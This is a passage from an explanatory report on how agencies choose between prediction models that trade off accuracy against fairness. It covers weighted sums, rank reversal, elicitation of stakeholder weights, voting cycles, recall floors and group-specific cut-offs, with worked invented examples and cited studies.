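That could happen in two ways. The second gain in fairness may be worth less than the first, as it would be for an agency that cares a great deal about reaching a floor of 0.80 and not at all about going further. Or each additional family lost may matter more than the last, perhaps because the programme must find a certain number of families to keep its funding. Both views are reasonable, but an ordinary weighted sum can't express either, because it fixes one exchange rate over the whole range. B's failure to win is therefore a fault of the weighted sum only if the agency's exchange rate varies.

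A difference of one family could also change this result. If a retest gave B 59 families instead of 58, B would lie outside the line from A to C and would have the highest weighted score whenever a gain of 0.20 was worth between three and four families. If results varied as much between test periods as they did in Allegheny County, we could not tell from them which side of the line B is on.

### Repairs, and the judgements they leave open

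The simplest way to prevent rank reversal is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the candidates. Monat recommends taking them from the best and worst values in the decision-maker's experience or imagination. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has done something similar for its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* fixed the life expectancy scale at 25 to 85 years, so no country's result could move the endpoints. With fixed scales, adding F or G would leave the scores of A and C unchanged.

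Someone still has to choose the endpoints, and that choice can change which model wins. With an accuracy weight of 0.55 and a recall ratio scale from 0.50 to 1.00, C beats A by 0.63 to 0.53 if the accuracy scale runs from 50 to 65 families. If the accuracy scale starts at 55 instead, A beats C by 0.48 to 0.45. In *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS*, Shih, Shyur and Hu (2026) similarly note that a method with fixed reference points is fully stable, but that its results may depend heavily on the points people choose. Fixed scales don't help B either, because the lines of equal score are still straight.

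A curved value function, which lets equal steps on a criterion have unequal value, can help B. Morton describes a way to find the curve by repeatedly splitting a range in half. Stakeholders would name the recall ratio at which the improvement from 0.60 is worth as much as the remaining improvement to 1.00. If they say 0.70, that ratio scores 0.5. If they then split the rest of the range at 0.80, which is B's ratio, B scores 0.75 on this criterion instead of the 0.50 it had on the straight scale. With accuracy still on its straight scale and a weight of 0.55, B wins with 0.57, against 0.55 for A and 0.45 for C. The answers have to come from people because, as Morton stresses, rescaling is an automatic calculation and doesn't represent anyone's preferences.

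Some analysts multiply the criteria instead of adding them, so that a very good result on one cannot fully make up for a very bad result on another. Multiplying families by recall ratio gives 37.2 for A, 46.4 for B and 55 for C, so C wins. But if the agency first rescales each criterion so that the worst of the three candidates gets zero, A and C each have a zero on one criterion, their products are zero, and B wins. Multiplying requires no stated weights, but it still implies exchange rates between the criteria, and these vary with the models' scores.

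Those hidden rates can be startling. In 2010 UNDP changed its Human Development Index from an average of the three components to a geometric mean, which is based on their product. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the new index. It was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. UNDP made the change to stop treating the components as perfect substitutes, but it also lowered the value the index placed on a longer life in all but eight of 169 countries.

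A prediction contest run by the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), a research agency in the US Department of Justice, also used a product. Entrants forecast which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, give the formula for the fairness prizes:

score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap in false positive rates)

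The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none). The gap is the difference between Black and white people. A forecast of 0.5 or more counted as predicting an arrest.

The formula sets an exchange rate between accuracy and fairness. For a model with a Brier score of 0.19 and no gap, adding a gap of one percentage point lowers the score as much as worsening the Brier score by 0.0081. Among the accuracy prizes for first-year forecasts about men, the Brier scores of the winning large business and the fourth-placed small business differed by 0.0022. A gap of about 0.3 percentage points would cancel that difference. After the contest, the National Institute of Justice still listed the proper balance between fair and accurate forecasts as a question for further research.

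The formula also rewarded a useless forecast. Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, lowered every forecast of 0.5 or more to just under 0.5. The model then predicted that nobody would be arrested, so it had no false positives and no gap. It scored as well as or better than more sophisticated methods. They used this method in their own entry for women and placed first, third and second in the three rounds. Wheeler, in *Learning a fair loss function in pytorch*, suggests that it would probably make more sense to add a fairness penalty than to multiply by it. But the Brier scores of all the models Mohler and Porter tested were between 0.192 and 0.193, so a model with no gap would also do very well if the penalty were added. The score left out the agency's need to identify people at high risk.

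Other methods measure each model's distance from an ideal point, which here combines A's 62 families with C's recall ratio of 1.00. The weighted Tchebycheff method multiplies each model's shortfall on each criterion by that criterion's weight, then picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With the criteria scaled from 0 to 1 and an accuracy weight of 0.55, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.45 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.55 for C, so B wins. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, a version of this method finds all three policies. *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) cautions that the method can also return dominated options.

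These methods can favour compromise as strongly as weighted sums favour extremes. Here, B wins for any accuracy weight from about 0.33 to 0.64. The agency would need a reason to care only about a model's largest shortfall, and it would still have to choose the weights and the ideal point. If it bases the ideal point on the candidate models, adding a new model can move that point. Shih and colleagues show that TOPSIS, a popular method that compares each option's distances from the best and worst points, is prone to rank reversal, partly for this reason.

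### When an additive score is valid

Morton sets out the conditions that a person's preferences must meet before a sum of separate values can represent them. The person must be able to rank every pair of options, and the rankings must not be circular. The officials in the argument from small improvements fail the first condition because they could not rank A and C.

The criteria must also be preferentially independent, meaning that people can value performance on one without knowing the level of the other. For two criteria, this leads to a test called the Reidemeister condition. Suppose a stakeholder thinks that a rise in the recall ratio from 0.60 to 0.70 would exactly make up for a fall from 62 families to 58, and that a rise from 0.80 to 1.00 would too. In a sum, the two rises must then have the same value, so if the first also makes up for a fall from 55 families to 52, the second must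 as well. Given some technical assumptions, a valid sum exists if and only if the person's judgements are always consistent in this way.

This condition allows curved value functions. A weighted sum of linear scales also requires a constant exchange rate between criteria, which is a much stronger condition.

A weighted sum assumes that the value of one criterion does not depend on the score on another, and this can fail when the range of scores is wide. Equal recall may matter a great deal in a programme that finds 55 families and very little in one that finds two. If the models under comparison all find between 55 and 62 families, a sum may be close enough. Morton gives a similar case from health economics, where extra quality of life is worth nothing if it lasts for no time, so health economists multiply years by quality instead of adding them. Wide fixed scales prevent rank reversal, but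 they make it more likely that the agency is adding up values that depend on each other.

Interpretability may also fail the test. Being able to tell when to override a score is worth more if the model makes many mistakes, so the value of a readable scorecard depends on its accuracy. In such cases, Morton advises restructuring the criteria or using a formula that is not a simple sum. The agency could, for example, replace accuracy and interpretability with the number of correct choices after caseworkers have reviewed the list, although it would need a field trial to measure that. It should also avoid counting the same thing twice. Including both precision and overall recall would give accuracy extra weight that nobody had decided to give it.

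## Can people state their weights, and can a group's weights be combined?

A person whose values meet every condition for a weighted sum may still be unable to state the weights. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose by modelling their values, have tested this for decades by asking people for their weights in different ways. Most participants were students with nothing at stake, so officials choosing a prediction model may make larger or smaller errors than they did. The officials would probably make the same kinds of error, because some of these also occur in real planning decisions.

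### Importance ratings ignore the range

The simplest way to get a weight is to ask people how important a criterion is. Their answer should depend on the criterion's range, because in a rescaled score the weight stands for the whole step from the worst candidate to the best. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods in two experiments. People who rated importance directly did not adjust their weights to the range. In swing weighting, people compare the steps from worst to best, and in the trade-off method they change one option until they like it as much as another. People using these two methods did adjust their weights, but by less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, had also found adjustments that were too small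 with both methods in their own study.

A stakeholder who adjusts their weights only partway can end up with the wrong model. Once model F was on the list, keeping the old exchange rate required raising the accuracy weight from 0.55 to 0.68. If the stakeholder raises it only to 0.60, C beats A by 0.65 to 0.60.

The same problem has occurred in real projects. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a project in which direct ratings gave economic objectives a low weight and the most expensive option ranked first, which surprised two stakeholders. In a wind farm case, one stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, on a scale of 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs.

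### The same person gives different weights

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, recruited 407 people over the internet, most of them students. Each person named three jobs or careers relevant to them and two to five criteria for judging them, then weighted the criteria by five methods in random order. All five methods put the same job first for 281 people (69%) and gave the same full ranking for 227 (56%). For nearly a third of participants, the top choice among only three options therefore depended on the method. On average, participants were about equally satisfied with the scores from every method, so their reactions did not show which result to trust.

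Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, traces the differences to the numbers people choose. In one method, people first give the least important criterion 10 points and then tend to go up in tens. With four criteria, they might give 10, 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, they first give the most important criterion 100 points, and the same person might then give the others 90, 80 and 70. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the top criterion gets 0.50 by the first method and 0.29 by the second, although the order is the same. Pöyhönen concludes that the numbers people give mostly reflect this order, whereas the formula treats them as exact ratios.

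Verbal judgements of importance are also an unreliable source of weights, because the result depends on how the words are converted into numbers. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method, people compare two criteria at a time with phrases such as "strongly more important". The usual scale converts that phrase to a ratio of 5 to 1, and an alternative scale converts it to 2.33 to 1. Participants used the phrase about equally often with both scales (22% and 18% of the time). With two criteria, the same words would therefore give the more important one a weight of 0.83 or 0.70, depending on the scale.

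The trade-off method needs no points, but its results depend on which criterion serves as the reference. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about flats that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. People's second most important criterion got an average weight of 0.272 when they traded the other criteria against their most important one, and 0.331 when they traded against their least important one. Consistent answers would have produced the same weight both times. For one participant, the two weights differed by 0.66. Using both sets of questions together gave an average of 0.299, a sensible compromise that nobody can check against a true weight.

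### Splitting a criterion changes its weight

Suppose a stakeholder gives accuracy 100 points and fairness 80, so fairness has a weight of 0.44. The developers then split fairness into a recall ratio by race and another by disability, and the stakeholder gives them 80 and 70 points. Fairness now has 150 of the 250 points, a weight of 0.60, although the stakeholder cares about it no more than before.

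Early experiments found that splitting a criterion into parts raises its total weight. Pöyhönen objected that these experiments relied on averages over large groups, which at worst are "nobody's opinions". When Pöyhönen and coauthors looked at individuals, they found that splitting could either raise or lower a criterion's weight. An agency therefore can't correct for the effect by a fixed amount.

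Marttunen and colleagues looked for such effects in 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions. In most of these decisions, people first weighted a few main objectives and then divided each weight among the detailed criteria under it. The researchers could compare large and small groups of criteria in 103 sets, and in 71% of those, criteria in the smallest group had a higher average weight than criteria in the largest. A single measure of interpretability under its own heading might therefore get more weight than any of four fairness measures that share a heading.

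Marttunen and colleagues found no support for the equalising bias, a suspected tendency to weight everything about equally. In 96 sets of weights, the lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest averaged 0.43. People evidently do distinguish between objectives, but we can't tell from the data whether the differences are right. Environmental objectives, for example, averaged 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. They suggest this gap may partly reflect who took part, and partly a feeling that the environment is morally more important than money. The word "fairness" may have a similar moral advantage over "precision".

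### Do people have weights before they see the options?

These results fit the view that people often work out what they want while answering. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) reports that most practitioners treat weighting as a way to construct preferences rather than discover them. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues) also states that stakeholders may not know their preferences until they see how a system performs under different trade-offs, but does not test this.

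The evidence comes from experiments in which the form of the question changes the answer. *Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice* (Selart, 1996) investigates the prominence effect, in which people give the more prominent of two attributes more weight when they choose between options than when they judge them. A stakeholder might pick A over C because finding families seems to be the point of the programme, but give C the higher mark when asked to rate both. The set of options also affects what people choose. Shoppers choose a brand more often once it becomes the compromise between two others, and the effect tends to be stronger when they expect to justify their choice.

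This counts against asking for weights before anyone has seen a model. It is also a problem for Chor and colleagues' proposal, because the list of models people are shown could influence their choice. Stakeholders might choose B simply because it lies between A and C.

### Swing weighting on models A and C

Swing weighting is the best available fix. It makes people think about the range, although it did not remove the bias in Fischer's experiments. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes a version that uses imaginary options. For models A and C, it could work as follows.

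1. The agency fixes the ends of each scale, for example 50 to 65 correctly chosen families and a recall ratio of 0.50 to 1.00.
2. The stakeholder imagines a model at the bottom of both scales, with 50 families and a ratio of 0.50.
3. The analyst asks which improvement the stakeholder would make first, to 65 families or to a ratio of 1.00. Suppose the answer is 65 families. That swing gets 100 points.
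4. The analyst asks how much the other swing is worth by comparison. Suppose the answer is 80 points.
5. Dividing by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.56 for accuracy and 0.44 for the recall ratio.

C then beats A by 0.63 to 0.53, but the stakeholder may have chosen 80 mainly because it is a round number. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most analysts check swing weights against a few trade-offs. Here the weights imply that raising the ratio from 0.60 to 1.00 is worth 9.6 families, so the analyst asks whether the stakeholder would give up nine families for it. If the stakeholder would give up six at most, that answer conflicts with the 80 points. To keep it, the stakeholder has to cut the recall swing from 80 points to 50, and A then beats C by 0.60 to 0.56.

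The method also needs no measure of interpretability, because stakeholders can directly judge the swing from an opaque ensemble to a ten-item scorecard. If they give this swing 20 points and a swing of 15 more families 100 points, they would give up three families for a model that staff can read. With 100, 50 and 20 points for the three swings, the scorecard D beats A by 0.54 to 0.53. This assumes that the value of a readable model doesn't depend on its accuracy, which may not be true.

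If the agency had taken the ends of the scales from A and C, the two imaginary models in step 3 would have been A and C, and the stakeholder would have had to choose between them before there were any weights. With two models and two criteria, swing weighting may therefore add little to a direct choice. It is more useful when an agency can apply a few answers to thousands of models.

### What the UK government permits

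*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, permits multi-criteria decision analysis with swing weighting for complex technical trade-offs, supported by an expert facilitator. It recommends against simple "weighting and scoring" because this lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency. The Government Analysis Function calls simple weighting by perceived importance "not a valid approach". A supplement updated in May 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important, but it should have little weight if all the cars are about equally safe.

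Officials may use even the approved method only to cut a long list of options to a shortlist, generally of about five. They must then compare those options by cost-benefit analysis, which values effects in money, or by cost-effectiveness analysis, which suits proposals whose main benefits have no monetary value. These rules cover spending proposals, not prediction models. By analogy, an agency could use weights to reduce thousands of models to a handful, but would need another way to choose between A, B, C and D.

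A small change in weights can change which option ranks first. An invented example in the supplement scores four options on four criteria. When the weights change from 25%, 50%, 10% and 15% to 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%, the leading option falls from 85 points to 82.5, and the runner-up rises from 78.5 to 83. According to the supplement, stakeholders may need to discuss the two options further or take both forward.

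### Averaging two people's weights

British facilitators are supposed to seek a consensus on each weight. A common alternative is to average people's weights. Of the 61 decisions that Marttunen and colleagues studied, 27 had average weights for each group of stakeholders, 20 had one average for everybody, and only 12 had individual weights.

Suppose one agency stakeholder cares only about accuracy and ranks the models A, B, C, while another cares only about the recall ratio and ranks them C, B, A. Averaging their weights gives each criterion a weight of 0.50. If each criterion is scored from 0 for the worst of the three models to 1 for the best, A and C tie at 0.50 and B comes last with 0.46, though both people rank it second.

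There is a case for putting B last. On these scales, B gives the first person 43% of the gain from A and the second person 50% of the gain from C. Tossing a coin between A and C would give each of them 50% on average. But if the group wants to spare both people their worst outcome, it should choose B.

A and C tie only because of the scales used. On the wider scales from the swing weighting example, the same average weights give C 0.67, B 0.57 and A 0.50, though neither person has changed their mind. The width of the scales should not matter to someone who cares about only one criterion. Averaging the weights assumes that the full accuracy scale is worth as much to the first person as the full recall scale is to the second, and nothing in their answers supports this.

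Averaging also gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. A stakeholder whose real accuracy weight is 0.55 can claim 1.00 to help A win. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class distorting weights to favour a preferred option as a motivational bias, and they consider all motivational biases hard to correct.

Groups can sometimes use ranges instead of an average. Pöyhönen describes a method in which people give an interval for each weight and revise it until one option dominates. Suppose everyone agrees that raising the recall ratio from 0.60 to 1.00 is worth between three and six families, and that equal increases in the ratio are worth the same. A then beats B and C at every value in that range, so the group doesn't need to agree on an exact number. This won't help the two stakeholders above, whose views are too far apart for any shared range to settle the choice.

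### Voting on whole models

Stakeholders could instead vote on the models directly. The two people above would deadlock, since they disagree about every pair. If a third stakeholder likes B best, B beats both A and C by two votes to one. The majority would then choose B, even though no weights on straight scales could select it.

Votes on pairs of models can also produce a cycle, in which a majority prefers one model to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. It does not arise if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The three voters' preferences fit this pattern if A, B and C are arranged by recall ratio.

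There is no cycle because, when an odd number of voters line up by their favourite models, the middle voter's favourite beats every other model. It beats any model to its left because the middle voter and everyone further right prefer it, and they form a majority. The same reasoning applies to models on its right. The pattern can break even with two criteria if someone ranks B last, as would a stakeholder who gave the criteria nearly equal weights on the narrow scales.

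A third criterion makes cycles easier to produce because the models may no longer lie on one line. Suppose three people compare A, C and the scorecard D.

| Stakeholder | What matters to them | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Director | correct choices only | A, D, C |
| Caseworker | a readable model, then the recall ratio | D, C, A |
| Community advocate | full parity, then correct choices | C, A, D |

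Two of the three prefer A to D, two prefer D to C, and two prefer C to A. Each model is somebody's last choice, but if the pattern held, the three models would lie on a line and the middle one would be nobody's last choice. Adding B doesn't resolve the cycle, since A and C would each beat it. The outcome depends on the order of the votes. C is chosen if the first vote is between A and D, because A wins that vote and then loses to C, while D is chosen if the first vote is between A and C, because C wins and then loses to D.

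A weighted score avoids cycles because numbers can always be put in order, but the group must first agree on weights and scales. A better voting rule can't entirely remove the problem either. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every rule for turning any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking has at least one of three defects: it lets one person dictate the result, it can overrule a unanimous preference, or it lets a third option affect how the group orders two others.

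### The case for facilitated weighting

Many decision analysts conclude from these errors that people should still set weights, but with help. Pöyhönen considers all the common methods acceptable in practice, but only if an analyst who knows their weak points guides people through consistency checks. The psychologist Jonathan Baron has studied how to measure trade-offs, such as the one between money and the risk of death. People's overall ratings of combinations of the two can shift with irrelevant features, including the range of values they see in a session. Baron considers it more promising to show people where their answers are inconsistent and ask them to resolve the conflicts.

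There is evidence that people make errors without facilitation, but less evidence that facilitation works. Small experiments by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggested that learning about the method can reduce the errors, but Pöyhönen calls these results very preliminary and leaves open whether a facilitator is enough. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that groups can become overconfident or polarised, which can make individual biases worse. The Government Analysis Function advises that when a group can't agree, the analyst should consider representing the different preferences in the model.

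The analysts' strongest point is that weighting can expose errors that go unnoticed when people choose without help. If a stakeholder picks B from a chart, a facilitator will find no weights that match the choice, because no constant exchange rate fits it. The facilitator must then ask whether the stakeholder has a good reason, such as a required minimum of 0.80, or simply settled on the middle option.

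## How are the trade-offs measured and shown instead?

An agency that doesn't assign weights still needs reliable figures and a way to present them to the people choosing a model. In the procedure that Chor and colleagues propose, developers' decisions at each step, from testing the models to presenting a few of them, affect which options stakeholders see.

### Testing on one period after another

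Chor and colleagues suggest a test date every three months for their list of 100 foster children. Although the list is monthly, children's circumstances change little from one month to the next, so monthly tests would take extra computing time and add little information. A model tested on the children in care on 1 July can learn only from children in care up to 1 January, because it takes six months to see whether a placement breaks down. The Los Angeles team used 11 test dates, six months apart, from January 2012 to January 2017.

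Developers can average each model's results over the periods, penalize models whose results vary widely, or count how often each model comes close to the best result of the period. The Los Angeles team picked its random forest because it balanced performance and stability. Chor and colleagues also recommend testing a simple benchmark, such as a ranking by one or two facts, to show how much the models improve on it.

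Chance has a large effect on these results. If model A's true rate is 62 correct choices in 100, a single test will often give anything from 57 to 67. The recall ratio is less stable because it is calculated from smaller counts. If 240 families in the comparison group and 220 in the disadvantaged group need support, and A finds 40 and 22 of them respectively, recall is 16.7% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.60. Chance typically moves this ratio by about 0.16 in either direction.

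Comparing models within the same period removes some of this noise. Suppose the agency has tested three of its models on six periods:

| Correctly chosen families | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 57 | 66 | 61 | 64 | 59 | 65 | 62 |
| Model B | 54 | 61 | 58 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 58 |
| Model D | 55 | 58 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 57 | 57 |

The ranges for A and B overlap, but A found three to five more families than B in every period. B found more than D in only three periods, the same number in one and fewer in two. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that A finds more families than B, but not that B finds more than D. D is one family behind B, and that gap may be due to chance, so developers should look at the error range on the difference between two models before they delete one as dominated.

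Picking the best of thousands of models also favours those that scored well by chance, so results on the data used for choosing can be far better than results on new data. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, chose cut-off scores for sepsis patients on one set of records and then applied them to new patients. When they used a single cut-off for everyone and aimed for equality between groups, the front covered 97% of the area between the worst and the ideal result on the original records, but only 16% on the new patients. The usual protection is to test the chosen model on a final period of data that was not used to choose it. In Los Angeles, 109 of the 150 people on the list for the first half of 2017 had a new case or booking. For the second half, whose outcomes the team did not yet have, the figure was 104.

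### Separate cut-offs for each group

Developers can create more options without training new models by keeping a model's scores but giving each group its own cut-off, known as a group-specific threshold. Rodolfa and colleagues did this in Los Angeles. Their procedure ranks people within each group by score, then repeatedly adds the next person from the group with the lowest recall (the share of its people in need who are already on the list) until the list is full. This requires a past period with known outcomes. For future lists, the team reused the number of places per group that had balanced recall in the latest such period, so recall on a new list is only approximately balanced.

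With two groups and 100 places, there are only 101 ways to divide the places, so an agency can test them all. Suppose model A gives 62 places to the comparison group and 38 to the disadvantaged group, and developers then move ten places to the disadvantaged group. Five of the ten families who drop off the list are in need, as are four of the ten who join. The list now includes 61 families in need, and the recall ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.81, so this version of A beats B on both criteria.

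If the scores are reliable, the first few moves usually reduce accuracy only slightly, as here, because families just above and just below the cut-off are about equally likely to be in need. Later moves reduce it more, because they add families from further down one ranking and remove families from higher up the other.

Some object that separate cut-offs treat people with the same risk differently. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that choosing a fairer but less accurate model does the same thing less visibly. Someone the more accurate model would have selected loses a place for the sake of fairness, and the agency had the data to know it. American law on such adjustments is unsettled. Some scholars think the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employment case, might prohibit them. Others answer that the harm in that case came from withdrawing a benefit already awarded, so the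 ruling does not stop an agency from changing how it makes future decisions.

Suppose the invented agency's lawyers advise against separate cut-offs. The agency then has the same candidates as before, but it now knows what it would lose by following the advice. B finds three fewer families than A with separate cut-offs, at almost the same recall ratio.

### A short table

The developers could remove E, which B clearly beats, and then give stakeholders a table like this one. Each range runs from the worst to the best result in the six test periods.

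| Option | Correctly chosen families out of 100 | Recall ratio | Can staff work out the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current waiting list | 30 (25–36) | 0.55 (0.30–0.88) | no score |
| A | 62 (57–66) | 0.60 (0.43–0.80) | no |
| B | 58 (54–61) | 0.80 (0.57–1.08) | no |
| C | 55 (51–59) | 1.00 (0.71–1.35) | no |
| D | 57 (53–61) | 0.75 (0.53–1.02) | yes |

Every model does much better than the waiting list, which may matter more to a family than the choice between B and C. The table does not show which families each model selects. A and B might have 90 of their 100 families in common, or only 40. Chor and colleagues therefore advise developers to compare the people selected and the features behind the scores, and to ask caseworkers whether these make sense. If two models are similar in all these respects and perform equally well, the choice between them may be arbitrary. If they differ, the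 agency could combine their recommendations.

### Setting a floor

A stakeholder who wants B can ask for it without stating a weight. The agency sets a floor of 0.80 on the recall ratio and picks the most accurate model that reaches it. A and D fall below the floor, and B is more accurate than C, with 58 families to 55. Engineers call this the epsilon-constraint method.

With two criteria, the agency can select any Pareto-optimal model by setting a suitable floor on one criterion and maximising the other, even if no weighted sum would select that model. To select B, it sets the floor at B's recall ratio. Any other model that met this floor and found more families would dominate B, and no such model exists. The agency also gets B if it sets a floor on accuracy of 57 correct choices and maximises the recall ratio. If it requires a model that staff can work out on paper, only D remains, and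 a floor of 0.80 on the recall ratio would rule out D too.

Setting the floor is still a value judgement. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 replaces B with C, which does worse by three families, so someone should be able to explain why 0.80 is enough. A model gains nothing by exceeding the floor and is rejected if it falls even slightly short. Since B's average is exactly 0.80, one more test period could disqualify it. The agency needs a rule for such cases, for example that a model passes unless its results fall clearly below the floor.

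Robertson and colleagues criticise methods that build a fixed fairness limit into training, because the levels a model can reach depend on the data and are hard to guess. An agency that sets its floor before testing may choose a level no model can reach, or one lower than it could have achieved. Waiting for the results can avoid both mistakes, but it also allows someone who already prefers B to propose a floor of 0.80 to get B chosen, and present the choice as a matter of principle.

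### How far could any model go?

Even a grid of thousands of models may leave out a better one. Wilms and Heitz work out the best results that any decision rule could achieve with a given set of records. They assume that the probability of the outcome is known for every combination of features, and they consider fairness measures that compare the average benefit or harm that decisions bring to each group's members.

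Their proof takes one group and holds its average benefit fixed. If a rule does anything other than apply one cut-off to the probabilities, shifting some decisions from people at one probability to people at another can make the decision-maker better off without changing the group's average. The best rule for the group is therefore a cut-off. Switching to that cut-off does not change the fairness score, which depends only on the groups' averages, so every Pareto-optimal rule consists of one cut-off per group.

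For equal recall, these are ordinary cut-offs that select people with high probabilities. For some other measures, the best rule can select the people *below* a cut-off. Wilms and Heitz give an example that fits a treatment with severe side effects. When a patient with the disease is treated, the patient and the decision-maker each gain 1. When a healthy patient is treated, the patient loses 1 and the decision-maker loses 0.5. Suppose one group benefits more than the other, and the decision-maker has to narrow the gap by lowering that group's average benefit. The table shows the expected effect of leaving one patient untreated.

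| Chance of having the disease | Loss to the patient | Loss to the decision-maker | Decision-maker's loss per unit of patient's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

In Wilms and Heitz's simulation, once the permitted gap fell below 0.18, the optimal rule for one of the groups refused treatment to the patients most likely to need it. Few people would accept such a rule, so an agency should check what a Pareto-optimal rule does to people before offering it as an option.

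Agencies can use the theory as a benchmark by taking their best estimates of probability, trying every combination of cut-offs, and seeing how far each candidate model falls short of the best results. To find the limit alone, they need only estimate how the probabilities are distributed within each group, which is easier than predicting each person's outcome. In the invented example, the shape of the front suggests that a better model than B is possible. With separate cut-offs on reliable scores, the first steps towards parity usually lose the fewest families, but here moving from A to B loses four and moving from B to C loses three. The version of A with separate cut-offs is one such better model.

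Wilms and Heitz tested the benchmark on census data by predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people and tried 10,000 pairs of cut-offs on 40,222 others. The resulting front dominated that of an existing method, which could not use group membership. At the most accurate point, the best cut-off was the same for both groups, so the existing method's shortfall there came from applying that cut-off imprecisely. When set to produce more equality, the existing method in effect applied different cut-offs to the two groups, even without data on group membership. Other features can reveal group membership, so a ban on separate cut-offs may not prevent a model from having a similar effect.

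The benchmark handles only one fairness score at a time and does not cover interpretability. Its limit depends on the features, so an agency can change it by collecting better data. The calculated limit may also be too low, because the agency has only estimates of the probabilities.

### Accurate predictions and good outcomes

Gupta and colleagues show that a model can be Pareto-optimal on the usual measures and still be a poor choice once people weigh the consequences of the decision. Using German credit records, they found the lending rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal recall. Many of these rules were no longer optimal when judged by the lender's expected profit and the benefit to applicants in each group. Searching directly for good combinations of profit and benefit produced better rules and a wider choice.

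How much profit the lender lost by being fair also depended on the aim. Under Rawls's principle, which is concerned only with the worst-off group, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum profit by using separate cut-offs for the groups. Removing all inequality between the groups left less than 75%. A lender that committed to "fairness" without seeing both figures would not have known which aim it had promised to meet or how much profit it would lose.

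To obtain these results, someone must assign numbers to outcomes, such as how much a refused loan harms an applicant who would have repaid it. Gupta and colleagues treat their own numbers as illustrations and recommend working them out with the people affected. An agency that uses this method still has to make some of the judgements it hoped to avoid by not using weights, but it can at least test whether the list of optimal models changes when the numbers change.

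Gupta and colleagues also found that lotteries can improve the options. Under their randomised rules, the chance of a loan rises gradually with the applicant's score instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a cut-off. This helped most when equality was the aim and the lender gained much more from a good loan than it lost from a bad one. Wilms and Heitz proved that fixed cut-offs are enough, but their proof covers a wider set of rules. It allows rules that select people below a cut-off, and it lets the cut-off differ between groups. Gupta and colleagues compared lotteries only with rules that select people above a cut-off, and some of their comparisons required the same rule for every group.

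### The options in Los Angeles

Rodolfa and colleagues gave the City Attorney's Office several options that all used the same model. The simplest was to prepare support plans for the 150 people at highest risk, which would leave Hispanic people underrepresented relative to their need. The alternatives differed in how they balanced recall and in whether the programme could grow.

| Option | People on the list | Aim |
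|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 150 | most correct choices |
| Equal recall | 150 | the same recall for every group |
| Proportional recall | 150 | higher recall for groups that return more often |
| Equal recall, expanded | 218 | every group raised to about 0.81% |
| Proportional recall, expanded | 228 | white 0.66%, Hispanic 0.80%, Black 1.04% |

Equal recall would help every group in proportion to its need, but leave the gaps between groups unchanged. Proportional recall was meant to close those gaps over time. Both aims depend on the plans working equally well for everyone, which the team said the office would need to check.

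With the list kept at its existing size, either kind of balance lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or about three fewer correct selections among 150 people. The expanded lists kept all 150 of the highest-risk people and added others, so fairness required about 50% more work from staff. An office that can fund the extra work may prefer this to taking anyone off the list.

The team also showed how many people from each group would be on each list. With 150 places, the equal-recall list included fewer Black people than the highest-risk list. The proportional-recall list kept their number closer to the original. A stakeholder who saw only "equal recall, two points less precision" might have supported that option without realising who would lose places.

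All of the options used a random forest of 1,000 trees, so the office could not see what it would lose by using a simpler model. The precision figures also had no error ranges. A difference of three people is small compared with how much precision varied between test periods, which for many of the models was from 70% to 80%.

### Interactive displays

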